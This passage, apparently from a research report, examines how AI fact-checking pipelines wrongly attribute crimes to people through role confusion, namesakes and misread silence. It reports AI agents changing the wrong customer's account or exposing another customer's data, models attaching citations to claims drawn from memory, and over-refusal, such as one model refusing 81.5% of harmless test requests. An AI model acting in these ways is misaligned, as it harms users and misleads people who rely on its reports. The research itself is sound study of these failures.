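The claim was that Barrett said at her 2020 confirmation hearing that she needed no notes because she had seven children and was used to stupid questions. Chen and colleagues report that DEFAME, an existing fact-checking agent, marked the invented remark as supported after finding a source confirming that she had displayed a blank notepad. The source established that she had no notes but gave no evidence that she had made the remark, which was the damaging part of the claim. Chen and colleagues' own agent, SkillCheck, treated the quotation separately from the circumstances,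 found no primary source for the wording and marked the claim as refuted. This single example shows that the error can happen, but not how often.

A later outcome is harder to detect from the article alone. A March report that Lindt had gone on trial remains accurate after a court acquits her in June. If the claim is only that she went on trial, the report entails it, and nothing prompts the verifier to search further. The claim is true but misleads readers if it omits the acquittal. The pipeline therefore needs a separate search for the verdict and any appeal, because a relevance search for the original claim may keep returning articles about the charge.

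### A system that starts from mentions

Some programs collect mentions of a person before judging the person. *Good/Evil Reputation Judgment of Celebrities by LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Tsuchida, Yokoyama and Utsuro, 2025) describes one for celebrities. The program searches for a celebrity's name, collects 20 web pages and has GPT-4o pick out the sentences that mention the celebrity. GPT-4o groups these sentences by topic, then judges whether the celebrity did something illegal, something legal but unethical, something that merely attracted criticism, or nothing particularly bad.

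With the web material, GPT-4o's overall judgment matched the researchers' in 21 of 22 cases, compared with 14 without it. Much of the improvement came from scandals too recent to be in the model's training data, so retrieval can bring a model up to date about people's own conduct. But the researchers did not separately test people who appear in the news only because of someone else's misconduct. A search for a victim or a court reporter would return many sentences that contain both their name and a crime, and the system would pass all of them to the judging step.

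The system also has no category for an unproven accusation, so it must place a person facing a charge either with the lawbreakers or in one of the groups for people who broke no law. In one case, GPT-4o judged a performer's comeback unethical, although the human judges saw nothing wrong with it. The earlier scandal may have influenced the model's judgment of a harmless topic, but one case is not enough to establish that.

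### What the tests leave out

None of these tests measures how often a verifier mistakes a reporter, witness, victim or lawyer for an offender. They also don't give separate results for accusations presented as findings, for denials, or for charges that ended in acquittal. The experiments with pronouns and merged sentences come closest, but their errors are synthetic and their texts are not specifically about damaging claims. The real rate of these mistakes could be higher or lower than any of the figures above.

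Measuring it would also require careful labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found that about 9% were ambiguous and nearly 7% had the wrong label. The most common ambiguity came from missing or indirect context, for example when the statement gave a person's full name but the document did not. A test built from cut-up news articles would contain many such cases, and its designers would have to decide whether the verifier had made a mistake or the passage had left out who committed the crime.

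### Checking the role before accepting the claim

The simplest remedy is to give the verifier the whole article. In the Lindt example, that restores Ost's name and lets the verifier connect him with the unnamed manager. This is easy with a typical news story, which is short, but harder with a long judgment or inquiry report.

*LongNovel* tested how well models detect errors in summaries of texts from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faithful and faulty summaries, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 75.5% on the shortest texts to 67% on the longest, and GPT-5.2 fell from 78.5% to 74%. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 78.5% to 83%, so longer documents do not reduce accuracy for every model.

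Splitting the novels into matched passages did not reliably help either. At 64,000 tokens, it reduced DeepSeek-V3's score from 68% to 51%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 81% to 83%. The researchers suggest that each passage requires another decision, so a weaker model accumulates more mistakes. For a long court document, a pipeline could instead retrieve the relevant passage with the pages around it and the section that identifies the parties, though even the complete document would not include a later acquittal.

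A second remedy is to ask the verifier "Who was convicted, and of what?" before showing it the claim. For this article, the answer should be "Paul Ost, of theft". The pipeline then compares that answer with "Mara Lindt was convicted of theft" and finds different names. Because the first question does not mention Lindt, it does not prompt the model to look for her guilt. But the searches in the Munich case already contained the accusation.

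Liu and colleagues' experiment offers some support for settling the connections between facts first, but the researchers supplied those connections, whereas this remedy relies on the model to find them. If the verifier has only the passage with the byline, the correct answer is that the passage doesn't name the convicted person. The model may still answer "Mara Lindt" if the prompt seems to require a name. The prompt should therefore allow "not stated" as an answer, and the pipeline should retrieve more of the article when the model gives it.

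The pipeline can also require the verifier to quote the sentence that supports its verdict, and a simple program can then check that the quotation appears in the source. Bai and colleagues found that one of their trained models scored 90.9% when it had to produce evidence sentences along with its explanation, while a version trained without them scored 69.9%. Those scores again measure whether the model named the right type of error, so they are only indirect evidence that quotations would stop false accusations.

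A quotation can contain all the right words without supporting the claim. "The man who threatened Mara Lindt was convicted of theft" includes every word of the claim that Mara Lindt was convicted of theft, but the person convicted is someone else, so the verifier must also state who was convicted in the quoted sentence. Requiring a single sentence to contain all the evidence would reject the true claim that Ost was convicted, because no sentence in the example article both names Ost and reports the conviction. The verifier should be able to quote several sentences, provided it explains how they identify the same person.

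Stricter rules tend to make a verifier accept fewer true claims. SkillCheck, which correctly rejected the Barrett quotation, failed to confirm a true claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lived in urban areas because it found no direct statistical evidence for that figure. Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to reject any claim unless the evidence supported every part, and in one version had it list the parts first. It accepted fewer false claims but also rejected more true ones. An editor may accept that tradeoff for a damaging statement about a person, but it doesn't make the verifier any better at working out people's roles.

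Swapping names can show whether a verifier distinguishes people's roles at all. The pipeline exchanges "Mara Lindt" and "Paul Ost" throughout the article but leaves unchanged the claim that Lindt was convicted. Only the altered article supports that claim, so the verdict should change. If the verifier returns "supported" both times, it is probably responding to the presence of her name. A second test keeps the original article and changes the claim to "Vera Holm was convicted of theft". If the verifier also accepts this claim about Holm, who was the judge, its verdict on Lindt cannot be trusted.

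*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) uses a similar method for a different problem. Its TrustSwap test swaps the labels that mark sources as high or low trust, but keeps the source text the same, to see whether the labels alone change the verdict. It does not swap people's names, so it cannot show how well the Lindt test would work.

Name swaps have limits. Swapping names can leave the wrong pronouns, ages or job titles in the text, and if a name is famous, what the model learned about that person in training may affect the result. If a passage doesn't name Ost, there is nothing to swap. The test also assumes that the article and the claim refer to the same Mara Lindt. If a court had convicted another woman of that name, the verifier could identify every role correctly and still accept the false claim about the reporter.

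## Can the checker tell two people with the same name apart?

A pipeline can usually separate two people with the same name when its sources give each person's birth date, official number or career. But many web pages give only a name, a job and perhaps a town, and a pipeline that checks claims one at a time may not even compare those. In his lawsuit, Ashley MacIsaac alleges that he was confused in this way with someone who has the same surname.

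Suppose a court did convict a Mara Lindt of theft, but she is a 52-year-old bookkeeper from Ellmark. The court reporter of the same name is 38 and lives in Tarnau. A news story about the bookkeeper's trial entails the claim "Mara Lindt was convicted of theft". The claim is false only if it comes from a text about the reporter, and the pipeline loses that context when it checks the claim on its own.

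### True sentences that describe nobody

Wikipedia has pages for two men named Dick Hanley, a swimmer and an American football coach. Chiang and Lee gave Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from 2023, passages from Wikipedia and asked it for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model combined the swimmer's birth year, 1936, with the coach's year of death, 1970. One page or the other supported every claim in the biography, but together the claims described a man who never existed.

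The paragraph that mixes up the swimmer and the coach scores 100% on FActScore, the share of a text's claims that Wikipedia supports. Any Wikipedia page counts, so the swimmer's page can support one sentence and the coach's page the next. Citations don't expose the mix-up either, because each link can lead to a page that supports the sentence beside it.

Chiang and Lee's corrected measure, D-FActScore, is also the share of claims that are supported, but it checks each claim against only one person's page. To choose the page, it groups the claims that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about one individual, then finds the person in the source who best fits each group. If seven claims in a ten-claim biography are true only of the swimmer and three only of the coach, FActScore would be 100%. D-FActScore would be 70%, because it would check all ten claims against the swimmer's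 page.

The researchers collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. Llama scored 94.8% under FActScore but 78.4% under D-FActScore. Tulu, another open model, dropped from 91.9% to 83.2%, and ChatGPT from 98.3% to 92.1%. Llama beat Tulu on FActScore because it copied sentences accurately, but it was worse at keeping track of whom they described. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person with the name.

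All three models are long out of date, but the flaw in the measure remains in any pipeline that checks each claim against every page it can find.

D-FActScore would not fully protect the reporter. If a chatbot's paragraph about her consists mostly of facts about the bookkeeper, the bookkeeper will be the best match, so the conviction will pass and the reporter's real details will fail. The score would drop, a sign that something is wrong, but the measure cannot identify which woman the user asked about. The automatic version also misses some of the blending. For Llama, the gap between the two scores was 8.9 points with the automatic version and 16.4 with human annotators.

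Wikipedia makes the task easier because its facts are already sorted into one page per person. Chiang and Lee point out that a checker on the open web must do this sorting itself. For a doctoral student who isn't on Wikipedia, it might find a LinkedIn profile and several lists of publications under the same name. It would then have to work out which ones belong to the same person, perhaps by finding a personal homepage that links to them.

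### How much identifying detail should a claim carry?

Another remedy is to add identifying details to the claim, so that "Mara Lindt was convicted of theft" becomes "Mara Lindt, the court reporter from Tarnau, was convicted of theft". The story about the bookkeeper then no longer supports it. As the example of the footballer Ann Jansson showed, the name stays ambiguous if the claim includes too little detail, but few sources contain all the facts needed to check it if it includes too much.

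Gunjal and Durrett automated this choice in two stages. GPT-4 Turbo first judges, from its own knowledge, whether several people share the name and what kind of detail would separate them, such as a profession, birth year or place. It then adds that detail to the claim if needed, so it adds a description for "Charles Osgood" but not for "Julius Robert Oppenheimer". This works less well for private individuals, because a model whose training data didn't include the bookkeeper may treat "Mara Lindt" as unambiguous and add nothing.

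When several details would identify the person, Gunjal and Durrett choose the one that lets the most documents support the claim. For Jason Martin, they prefer "rugby player" to "former player for North Queensland Cowboys" because more pages about him will confirm it.

They also tested whether rewriting a claim can add too much detail. In one example, "The album was released in 2018" became "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". An article that gives the date but doesn't describe the album as a compilation supports only the original claim. The researchers generated articles with such gaps and counted how often a claim lost support after rewriting even though the article still supported its central fact. This happened to 13.4% of claims with a simple rewriting prompt and 3.9% with the more restrictive prompt from SAFE. The researchers inspected these cases and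 judged that the rewriting had added too much in 72.5% and 43.8% of them respectively.

An added detail can also be false, because the rewriting step usually takes it from the text being checked. If a chatbot wrongly places the reporter in another town, sources about her real work will fail to support even true claims. The danger is greater with an accusation. A chatbot that has confused the two women may describe the reporter as a 52-year-old from Ellmark, and the rewritten accusation will then match the story about the bookkeeper exactly. The identifying details should therefore come from the user's question or from a page known to be about the right person.

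Tests of claim extraction can avoid this problem. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of extracting claims from biographies and reports the best results from an adaptation of Metropolitansky and Larson's method. But each pair of Wikipedia articles in the study was already linked to the same woman, so the methods never had to tell namesakes apart.

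### Agreement and conflict

Entity resolution checks whether the details about a person in two records or pages agree or conflict. A name alone is weak evidence. *When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested this on people from the Mongol world, including two historical figures whose names both appear as Oghul Qaimish. Five language models judged five pairs of different people with identical names. The models got none of the 25 decisions right from the names alone, but with descriptions drawn from historical sources, they got 24 right and abstained on the other.

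Seeing names could even make a model worse at telling people apart. Qwen3-8B, a small model, correctly separated ten pairs of people when it saw only their descriptions, but mistook each pair for one person when the researchers put the names back. The test of identical names is small, and the researchers had already attached the right description to each name, which a web checker has to do itself.

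How much a matching detail proves depends on how many other people share it, and the likelihood ratio measures this. Suppose four women in the country are named Mara Lindt, and a story about a conviction could equally well concern any of them. The odds that it concerns the reporter are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. If the story gives the convicted woman's age as 38, the same as the reporter's, and each of the other women has a 1 in 50 chance of being that age, the match has a likelihood ratio of about 50. The odds rise to 50 to 3, or 94%. If the story instead gives only the reporter's town, and each of the others has a 1 in 4 chance of living there, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 57%.

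The probabilities of several matches can be multiplied only if the matches are independent. "Court reporter" and "member of the press club" add little to each other, because most court reporters in a town may belong to the club.

Conflicts vary in strength too. Different birth dates almost rule out a match unless one is a typing error, and different national identity numbers are even stronger evidence against a match. Different towns or employers may only mean that someone moved or changed jobs. A missing detail isn't evidence either way, though a system may have a rule that treats it as evidence.

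### Why 98% on sanctions lists does not carry over to web pages

Banks must check their customers against sanctions lists, where the same person may appear under several spellings and different people may share a name. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) released 755,540 pairs of records from 293 such lists and registers, each labelled by whether both records refer to the same entity. Analysts judged about two-thirds of the pairs, and the rest are matches that followed automatically from those judgments.

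The best open model, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with an optimised prompt, reached an F1 score of 98.23%, compared with 98.95% for GPT-4o. F1 combines precision, the share of "same" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of true matches that the model finds.

Two men named Khalid Mehmood appear on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. An older rule-based matcher gave them a score of 0.98 on a scale where 1 means they are certainly the same man. But their records give different identity numbers, fathers' names and home cities, so a model that compares these fields can tell them apart.

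The F1 score makes every system look better than it is, because 77% of the pairs are matches. A program that always answered "same" would score 87%. The rate at which a model merges two different entities is more useful for a falsely accused person. The DeepSeek model's precision and recall imply that it merged between 4% and 5% of the pairs that should have stayed separate.

Choi (2026) used a harder set of pairs in *Beyond coauthorship*. While building a database of transportation research, Choi found 372 pairs of author records that shared a surname, a first initial and at least two coauthors, but that automatic matching had not merged. For every pair, Choi gave both Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet the names, main journals, three paper titles and shared coauthors, along with whether each author had an ORCID (a researcher's identification number). The models could answer "same", "different"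 or "unsure".

The two models' results matched for 157 pairs, or 42%, but for 96 of those neither gave a definite answer. They agreed on "same" or "different" for only 61 pairs. They contradicted each other on only 11, with one answering "same" and the other "different". In most disagreements, Sonnet gave a definite answer and Haiku didn't.

Both models were highly confident that seven pairs were the same person, and Choi confirmed six. The seventh pair was Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, two different researchers with overlapping collaborators. Shared coauthors are good evidence that two records belong to the same person when the records come from unrelated places, but they are much weaker evidence within one laboratory, where colleagues have the same coauthors anyway.

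The 42% and 98% figures can't be compared directly, because the first measures agreement between models and the second measures performance against analysts' labels. The data also differed. Smith and colleagues included many clear matches and records with birth dates or identity numbers. Choi kept only cases that automatic matching had left unresolved, with paper titles and coauthors as the main evidence. Choi also allowed uncertain answers, which Smith and colleagues did not.

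A web page about a crime is often more like Choi's borderline cases than like a sanctions record. It may give a name, an occupation and a town, and two people can share all three.

The checker's answer also depends on its instructions. In their standard prompt, Smith and colleagues told models to answer "same" unless they found an explicit conflict, and not to treat missing data as evidence of difference. These instructions are reasonable for sanctions records, which often omit details, especially if an analyst reviews the matches. But if a story gives only the name Mara Lindt and the crime, a checker following them would attribute the bookkeeper's conviction to the reporter, because the story has no details that could conflict with the reporter's.

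### Fixing the identity before the search

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note*, built agents that compile biographies of politicians and officials from the web. Before searching, each agent receives identifying details such as the person's full name, birth year, nationality and known offices. It must confirm that all the information is about that person and exclude facts about namesakes. When the researchers evaluate the biography, they count any facts about namesakes as errors.

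Christos P. Panagopoulos, Greece's ambassador to the United States from 2012 to 2016, was a difficult case because he had no Wikipedia page and a search for his name prominently returned a physicist. The agent ran 20 rounds of searches, which returned 245 results. It used the ambassador's middle initial, birthplace, legal education and diplomatic career to select 25 sources, none of them about the physicist. The evaluators found no unsupported claims in the resulting biography.

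This is one successful example. About 90% of the agents' claims about American and other OECD officials had support, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining errors involved namesakes. Their check could also miss namesake errors, because it compared each claim with all the pages the agents had saved for that official. If one agent saved a page about a namesake, that page could support another agent's mistake.

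Officials are also easier to identify than most people, since few others have held the same offices in the same years. A private person may have no comparable public record.

### When the search hides the other person

Identifying details help only if the checker detects that it needs them. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to act on a record, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight when two reservations had that name. When the search listed both reservations, 36 older agents still acted on one in 20% of runs. When it showed one but reported two matches, they acted in 54%. When it showed one and gave no sign of the other, they acted in 79%, almost exactly as often as when only one reservation existed.

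When the search gave a count, the newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 versions, always looked up the second reservation and never cancelled. When nothing indicated a second reservation, they cancelled in 93% to 100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can avoid this by being smarter. If everything an agent can read is the same whether there is one match or two, it will act equally often in both cases before it asks a question. Instructions to be careful don't solve the problem, because they make the agent hesitate as much over a single record as over a hidden pair.

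The researchers then added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the lookup listed the wrong customer first, 13 older agents changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The table compares four lookups when the user knew their own street address, with results averaged over both orders in which the lookup could list the two customers.

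| What the lookup returned | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with part of the street hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Nothing until the user's street matched a record | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Agents completed 66.0% of tasks when only one customer in the shop had the name, so the street check did not reduce task completion. The check's two zeros follow from its design, provided the user gives a true address. Hiding part of the address was less private than the table suggests, because agents often read out the other customer's street name when they asked which account the user meant.

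Zhao and colleagues studied account records, but a web search used for fact-checking can hide a second person in a similar way. A query for "Mara Lindt convicted theft" favours pages about the bookkeeper's trial. The reporter's own page contains her name but doesn't mention theft, so it may rank too low to reach the verifier. If so, the verifier receives several consistent stories about one Mara Lindt and no evidence that there are two.

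### What to do when identity stays uncertain

A safer pipeline would first search for the name and whatever the user has revealed about the person, leaving out the accusation. It would sort the pages by individual before checking any claim, and keep pages separate when it was unsure whom they described. Choi took this approach with author records and held back 150 possible merges, because looser rules would have combined different people with the same name at the same institution. Existing databases may already combine people this way. Choi found one record for a researcher named Long Chen with more than 490 works from over 120 institutions, and declined to add another record to it.

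For a damaging claim, the pipeline should reverse the sanctions prompt's default. It should treat a page as being about the person only if the two don't conflict and also share a detail that few namesakes would have, such as a birth date or a particular post in a particular year.

If the pages don't show which person is meant, the system can ask the user, but the answer must distinguish between the candidates. In the shop experiment, the two newest models made 14 changes to accounts after raising a doubt about the customer's identity. Ten of these changes followed an answer that could not tell the two customers apart, and none followed an answer that did. It is also better to ask "Where does she work?" than "Do you mean the woman convicted of theft?", because the second question spreads the accusation the system is trying to check.

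Zhao and colleagues allow an agent to act before disclosing its doubts only if the user can still undo the action. A published accusation can rarely be undone, since readers may not see a correction. Adding "this may be a different Mara Lindt" helps little, because the reporter's name still appears beside the crime.

When it is unclear whether a source describes the same person, the verdict should be "not enough information", and the accusation should stay out of the text. This will exclude some true accusations, because a short court report may give little more than a name. The pipeline should record unresolved identity as the reason, so that an editor knows to look for a birth date or an employer instead of another story about the same trial.

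## What can a checker conclude when no source mentions the alleged act?

Suppose a chatbot writes that Mara Lindt, the court reporter from Tarnau, took a bribe to keep a defendant's name out of her newspaper. The checker searches for the claim, keeps only pages about the right woman and reads them correctly. None of them mentions a bribe. We would expect this result if the chatbot invented the accusation, because nobody publishes an article to say that a particular reporter did not take a particular bribe. But the pages would also not mention a bribe if she took one and nobody found out.

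### Refuted or not enough information?

A verdict of "refuted" needs evidence that conflicts with the claim. If the accusation is that Lindt collected the money in Tarnau on 3 May, a record showing that she was in a hospital abroad all that day would refute it. A complete official list can also refute a claim. For example, if a regulator publishes the name of every lawyer it has struck off, a lawyer's absence from the list refutes the claim that he was struck off. But many accusations have no date or place and concern acts that no list covers. When a search finds nothing about them, the correct verdict is "not enough information".

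Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) gave an early account of the problem in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*. One of their examples is the false claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make a COVID-19 vaccine. Before fact-checkers looked into it, no source stated that vaccine production would not kill sharks, because nobody had a reason to write that.

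The researchers examined how journalists at PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false or mostly false claims:

- In 20 cases, the journalists found evidence that contradicted the claim itself.
- In 49 cases, they traced the claim to its origin and showed that it rested on a misreading, a false assumption or a source that was not credible, such as a satirical article.
- In 5 cases, they rejected the claim because no trusted evidence supported it.
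- In the remaining case, they relied on expert statements.

A pipeline that only compares a claim with retrieved passages can refute it by finding a contradiction, but that was the main method for just 27% of these claims.

Tracing the origin sometimes works for AI answers too. In the Munich case, the linked pages showed that the answer had no basis in its sources, but they could not prove that the publishers had no connection with the dubious companies. If a chatbot writes an accusation from memory, there may be no source to trace.

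### What has changed since 2022

Glockner and colleagues found that existing test collections hid this difficulty. Some used false claims made by altering true ones, so contradicting evidence always existed. Others used real misinformation, but their evidence was either insufficient or included pages written after fact-checkers had published a verdict. The researchers found such leaked evidence for 69.7% of 16,244 false claims in MultiFC, a large collection of the second type. A model trained on MultiFC correctly classified 59% of PolitiFact claims for which they found leaked evidence and 26% of those for which they found none. A new accusation against a private person has no earlier fact-check to leak, so scores that depend on leaked evidence are a poor guide to such cases.

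Newer collections such as AVeriTeC pair real claims with evidence from the web and include a label for insufficient evidence. Systems still perform poorly on that label. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no entrant in AVeriTeC's second competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

An empty search is easier to recognise than a page that is on the right subject but doesn't settle the claim. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) tests small verifiers trained on scientific claims with different kinds of examples of "not enough information". The test used 54 cases in which human annotators had confirmed that the evidence was related to the claim but insufficient. A verifier trained with an empty placeholder as its example recognised none of the 54. Training on unrelated passages raised the rate to 22%, but that verifier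 marked 57% of the cases as supported. Training on related but insufficient evidence worked best, at 69%. A larger general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, handled such evidence well without special training, but failed in the same way after training on placeholders.

Pavlíček and colleagues found a similar gap with a newer model. They tested it on 65 claims whose correct label was "not enough information". When the model searched a small collection, which held nothing on the subject of 39 of the claims, it labeled 49 correctly. When it searched all of Wikipedia, which has pages on their subjects, it labeled only 14 correctly. In 48 of those 51 errors, it answered "supported" or "refuted".

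A search for Lindt and bribery would probably return her own reports on bribery trials. This would be the harder situation, because those reports neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

Verifiers can also fail to use evidence of a claim's origin. Pavlíček and colleagues describe four AVeriTeC claims that started on satirical or fabricated news sites. Their reference label was "refuted", but the verifier labelled them "not enough information" because the passages did not discuss the alleged events. That verdict is defensible, since a hoax site could describe a real event. But the checker should report the claim's origin alongside the verdict, because an editor would want to know that the accusation came from a hoax site.

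### Treating silence as falsity, as uncertainty or as a reason to use memory

Some newer checkers, like FActScore, have only two labels and so treat silence the same as contradiction. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) instead used three labels to check claims in encyclopedia articles that language models had written from memory. For GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia refuted 1.2% of the claims and left 30.5% unsettled. A two-label checker would have marked both groups "not supported", although Wikipedia contradicted only about 4% of the claims in them. These were ordinary encyclopedia claims, so the proportions for accusations could differ.

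A checker can leave the question open by using a third label for claims that the sources neither support nor refute. But most verification systems cannot predict this label reliably and end up choosing one of the other two, according to *MiniVer-V* (2026).

A verifier that finds nothing may also fall back on what its language model learned in training, which is often useful. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that every model judged claims better than chance without seeing any evidence, though correct evidence improved accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Relying on training is much more dangerous for accusations. A model is unlikely to have learned much about a private person, and what it has learned about someone like Martin Bernklau may be the same association between name and crime that produced the false accusation. If that model is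 also the verifier, it could confirm its own false accusation.

A model can cite a source for a claim that the source does not mention. *Cited but Unused* (2026) altered retrieved passages to remove a fact that a model remembered. When the model gave that fact anyway, it was answering from memory, yet it often attached a citation. For one model, an entailment checker that read the cited passages could barely distinguish these claims from claims that came from the passages, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is guessing. The remembered fact appeared in none of the 35 passages cited for it, while 96.5% of the claims drawn from passages had their fact in the cited text. In this experiment, a simple text search for the fact would have caught the claims from memory that the entailment checker missed.

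*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two manual tests that the developers of Apertus 1.5, an open language model from Swiss research institutions, ran before its release. In one, testers used a two-stage prompt that assumed a nonexistent lawsuit, to see whether the model would accept the lawsuit as real. In the other, they looked for biographies that identified a private person but got details of the person's life wrong.

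The model almost always rejected the invented lawsuit in English, German, French and Italian, but less often in Serbian, which the developers had included as an example of a language with relatively little training text. The biography results varied widely by language and name. The model usually refused to write a biography. Otherwise, it added a disclaimer or wrote something that readers could not reasonably connect to a real person. The developers judged these results good enough to release the model.

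The report gives no counts for either test, so the size of the Serbian problem is unknown. The tests also concern a model's own answers, whereas a pipeline would have to reject the claim about the lawsuit after reading search results. Still, the Serbian exception is a reason to test a checker separately in every language it will serve. When less is written in a person's language, there may be fewer sources to clear them, and the model may also be more likely to accept an accusation.

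### What silence is worth

The more likely someone would have been to report the act if it had happened, the more the lack of any mention lowers the probability that the accusation is true. The numbers in this calculation are only illustrative.

Take an accusation with a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If it concerns a prominent politician, journalists would probably have found out. Suppose the chance of finding no report is 5% if the accusation is true and 98% if it is false, which leaves a 2% chance that someone published a false report. The likelihood ratio is 0.05 divided by 0.98, or about 0.05. The probability that the accusation is true, given that the search found nothing, is then:

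(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

Now suppose the same accusation concerns a private person. Most misconduct by private people never reaches a newspaper, so the chance of finding no report might be 70% if the accusation is true and 99% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 0.7, and the probability is:

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.073, or 7%

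Finding no mention of the alleged act makes an accusation against a politician very unlikely to be true. It hardly changes the likelihood of an accusation against a private person whom nobody writes about, because the act would probably go unreported even if it had happened.

What a checker can conclude also depends on the alleged act. A murder trial usually leaves reports even if the defendant was previously unknown, whereas harassment at a small firm may leave none. A checker should therefore work out what records the act would normally produce and whether it has searched the places that would hold them.

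### When the checker has only one collection

Wikipedia, though convenient to search, omits a great deal even about people who have their own article. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which tried to reproduce the results of five methods for training models to be more accurate. They checked claims in AI-written biographies from 489 prompts, all about people with a Wikipedia article, first against web search results and then against the person's article. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did. For the model without extra training, the average share of supported claims in a biography fell from 35% with web search to 14% with Wikipedia.

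Both checks used the same biographies, so a developer who saw only the 14% could mistake gaps in the source for errors by the model. Some of the difference may come from the search, because the Wikipedia check retrieved passages of only 25 words and could have missed relevant text. Many people also have no Wikipedia article. Saeed and Razniewski found that Wikipedia covered 56.7% of the subjects their models chose to write about.

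Searching only Wikipedia can make an empty result much weaker evidence that an accusation is false. Suppose the web would contain a report of the politician's misconduct 95% of the time, as in the calculation above, but Wikipedia would include only two fifths of those reports. If the accusation is true, the chance of finding nothing rises from 5% with a web search to 62% with a Wikipedia search. After an empty Wikipedia search, the probability that the accusation is true is about 7%, roughly the same as for the private person. This calculation is also illustrative, since Amatya and colleagues measured ordinary biographical claims and Wikipedia may cover a politician's scandals more fully.

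A checker can also report that it found no evidence when it has retrieved some. Two of the researchers independently judged 300 claims, using the same web results as the automatic checker. Where they agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. "Unsupported" can therefore mean that no source exists, that the source is outside the collection, or that the checker misread it. A pipeline should record which collections it searched and which passages it read, so that an editor can tell these cases apart.

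### Withhold the claim or publish it with a warning?

When no source supports a damaging claim, a system can leave it out or publish it marked as unverified. In the example of the private person, 100 similar accusations would include about 7 true and 93 false. Withholding them all would keep about 7 cases of real wrongdoing from readers, while publishing them all with a warning would spread about 93 false accusations. Readers could not tell which accusations were true, because all would carry the same warning. The warning may not protect the publisher either, since Google's argument about disclaimers did not end James Keene's suit.

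Withholding unsupported claims also keeps out true ones, and this harms some people more than others. Misconduct tends to get little coverage where there are few local journalists or where the person responsible can discourage victims from speaking. Saeed and Razniewski also point out that Wikipedia favours Western subjects and under-represents the Global South. A rule that requires support from such a collection would leave out more true claims about people in the regions it covers less.

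Strict rules can also suppress claims that do have support. In Pavlíček and colleagues' main test, replacing weakly grounded verdicts with "not enough information" reduced the number of correct verdicts on 100 AVeriTeC claims from 71 to 65. Most of the drop came from an extra check on reported speech. The program applied this check to a claim that "35% of revenue goes to states" in Nigeria because it mistook "states" for a verb. Training a model to be cautious has a similar drawback. Apertus 1.5 became much better at declining questions about things that do not exist, but the smaller version's refusal rate on a test of harmless requests that can look harmful rose from 3.6% to 81.5% during the later stages of training. Xu and colleagues note that refusing some of those requests was reasonable.

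The choice between the two policies should depend on where the accusation came from. If a chatbot produced it without a source, the pipeline should delete it. Very little is lost, because the chatbot had no information about the act and would be right only by chance. A user who brings an accusation, perhaps as a victim or a witness, may know something that no published source contains. The system should still not repeat the accusation to others as fact, but a news organisation can pass it to an editor, who can look for documents and speak to the people involved.

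A user may also ask directly whether Lindt took a bribe. The system could answer that it searched the Tarnau newspaper's archive and the published court decisions and found no report of a bribe. This tells the user what the system searched, without repeating the accusation as a possibility or declaring it false.

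## Should some sources count for more than others?

After a search finds a page that accuses Mara Lindt, the checker has to decide how much to trust its publisher. Historians and journalists routinely make this judgment, but *Attacks by Content* (2025) notes that automated fact-checking traditionally has not.

A pipeline can apply reliability in three places:

- Filtering: the program searches only approved sites, or discards pages from distrusted publishers before it ranks the rest.
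- Reranking: the program keeps every page but moves those from trusted sources up the list.
- Telling the verifier: the program attaches the publisher's name or a description of the publisher to each passage, and the model takes it into account.

The pipeline in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) uses publisher ratings almost entirely to filter sources. It looks up each publisher's rating, picks the top-ranked credible source for each query and extracts the full text of that page.

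### Multiplying similarity by trust

In July 2026 a simple version of reranking appeared. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, retrieve three times as many documents as they need and reorder them with this formula:

score = similarity × reliability prior

Similarity measures how close the document is in meaning to the query. The reliability prior is a number for how much a type of source is trusted before its content is read.

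| Type of source | Reliability prior |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated content | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated content | 0.30 |

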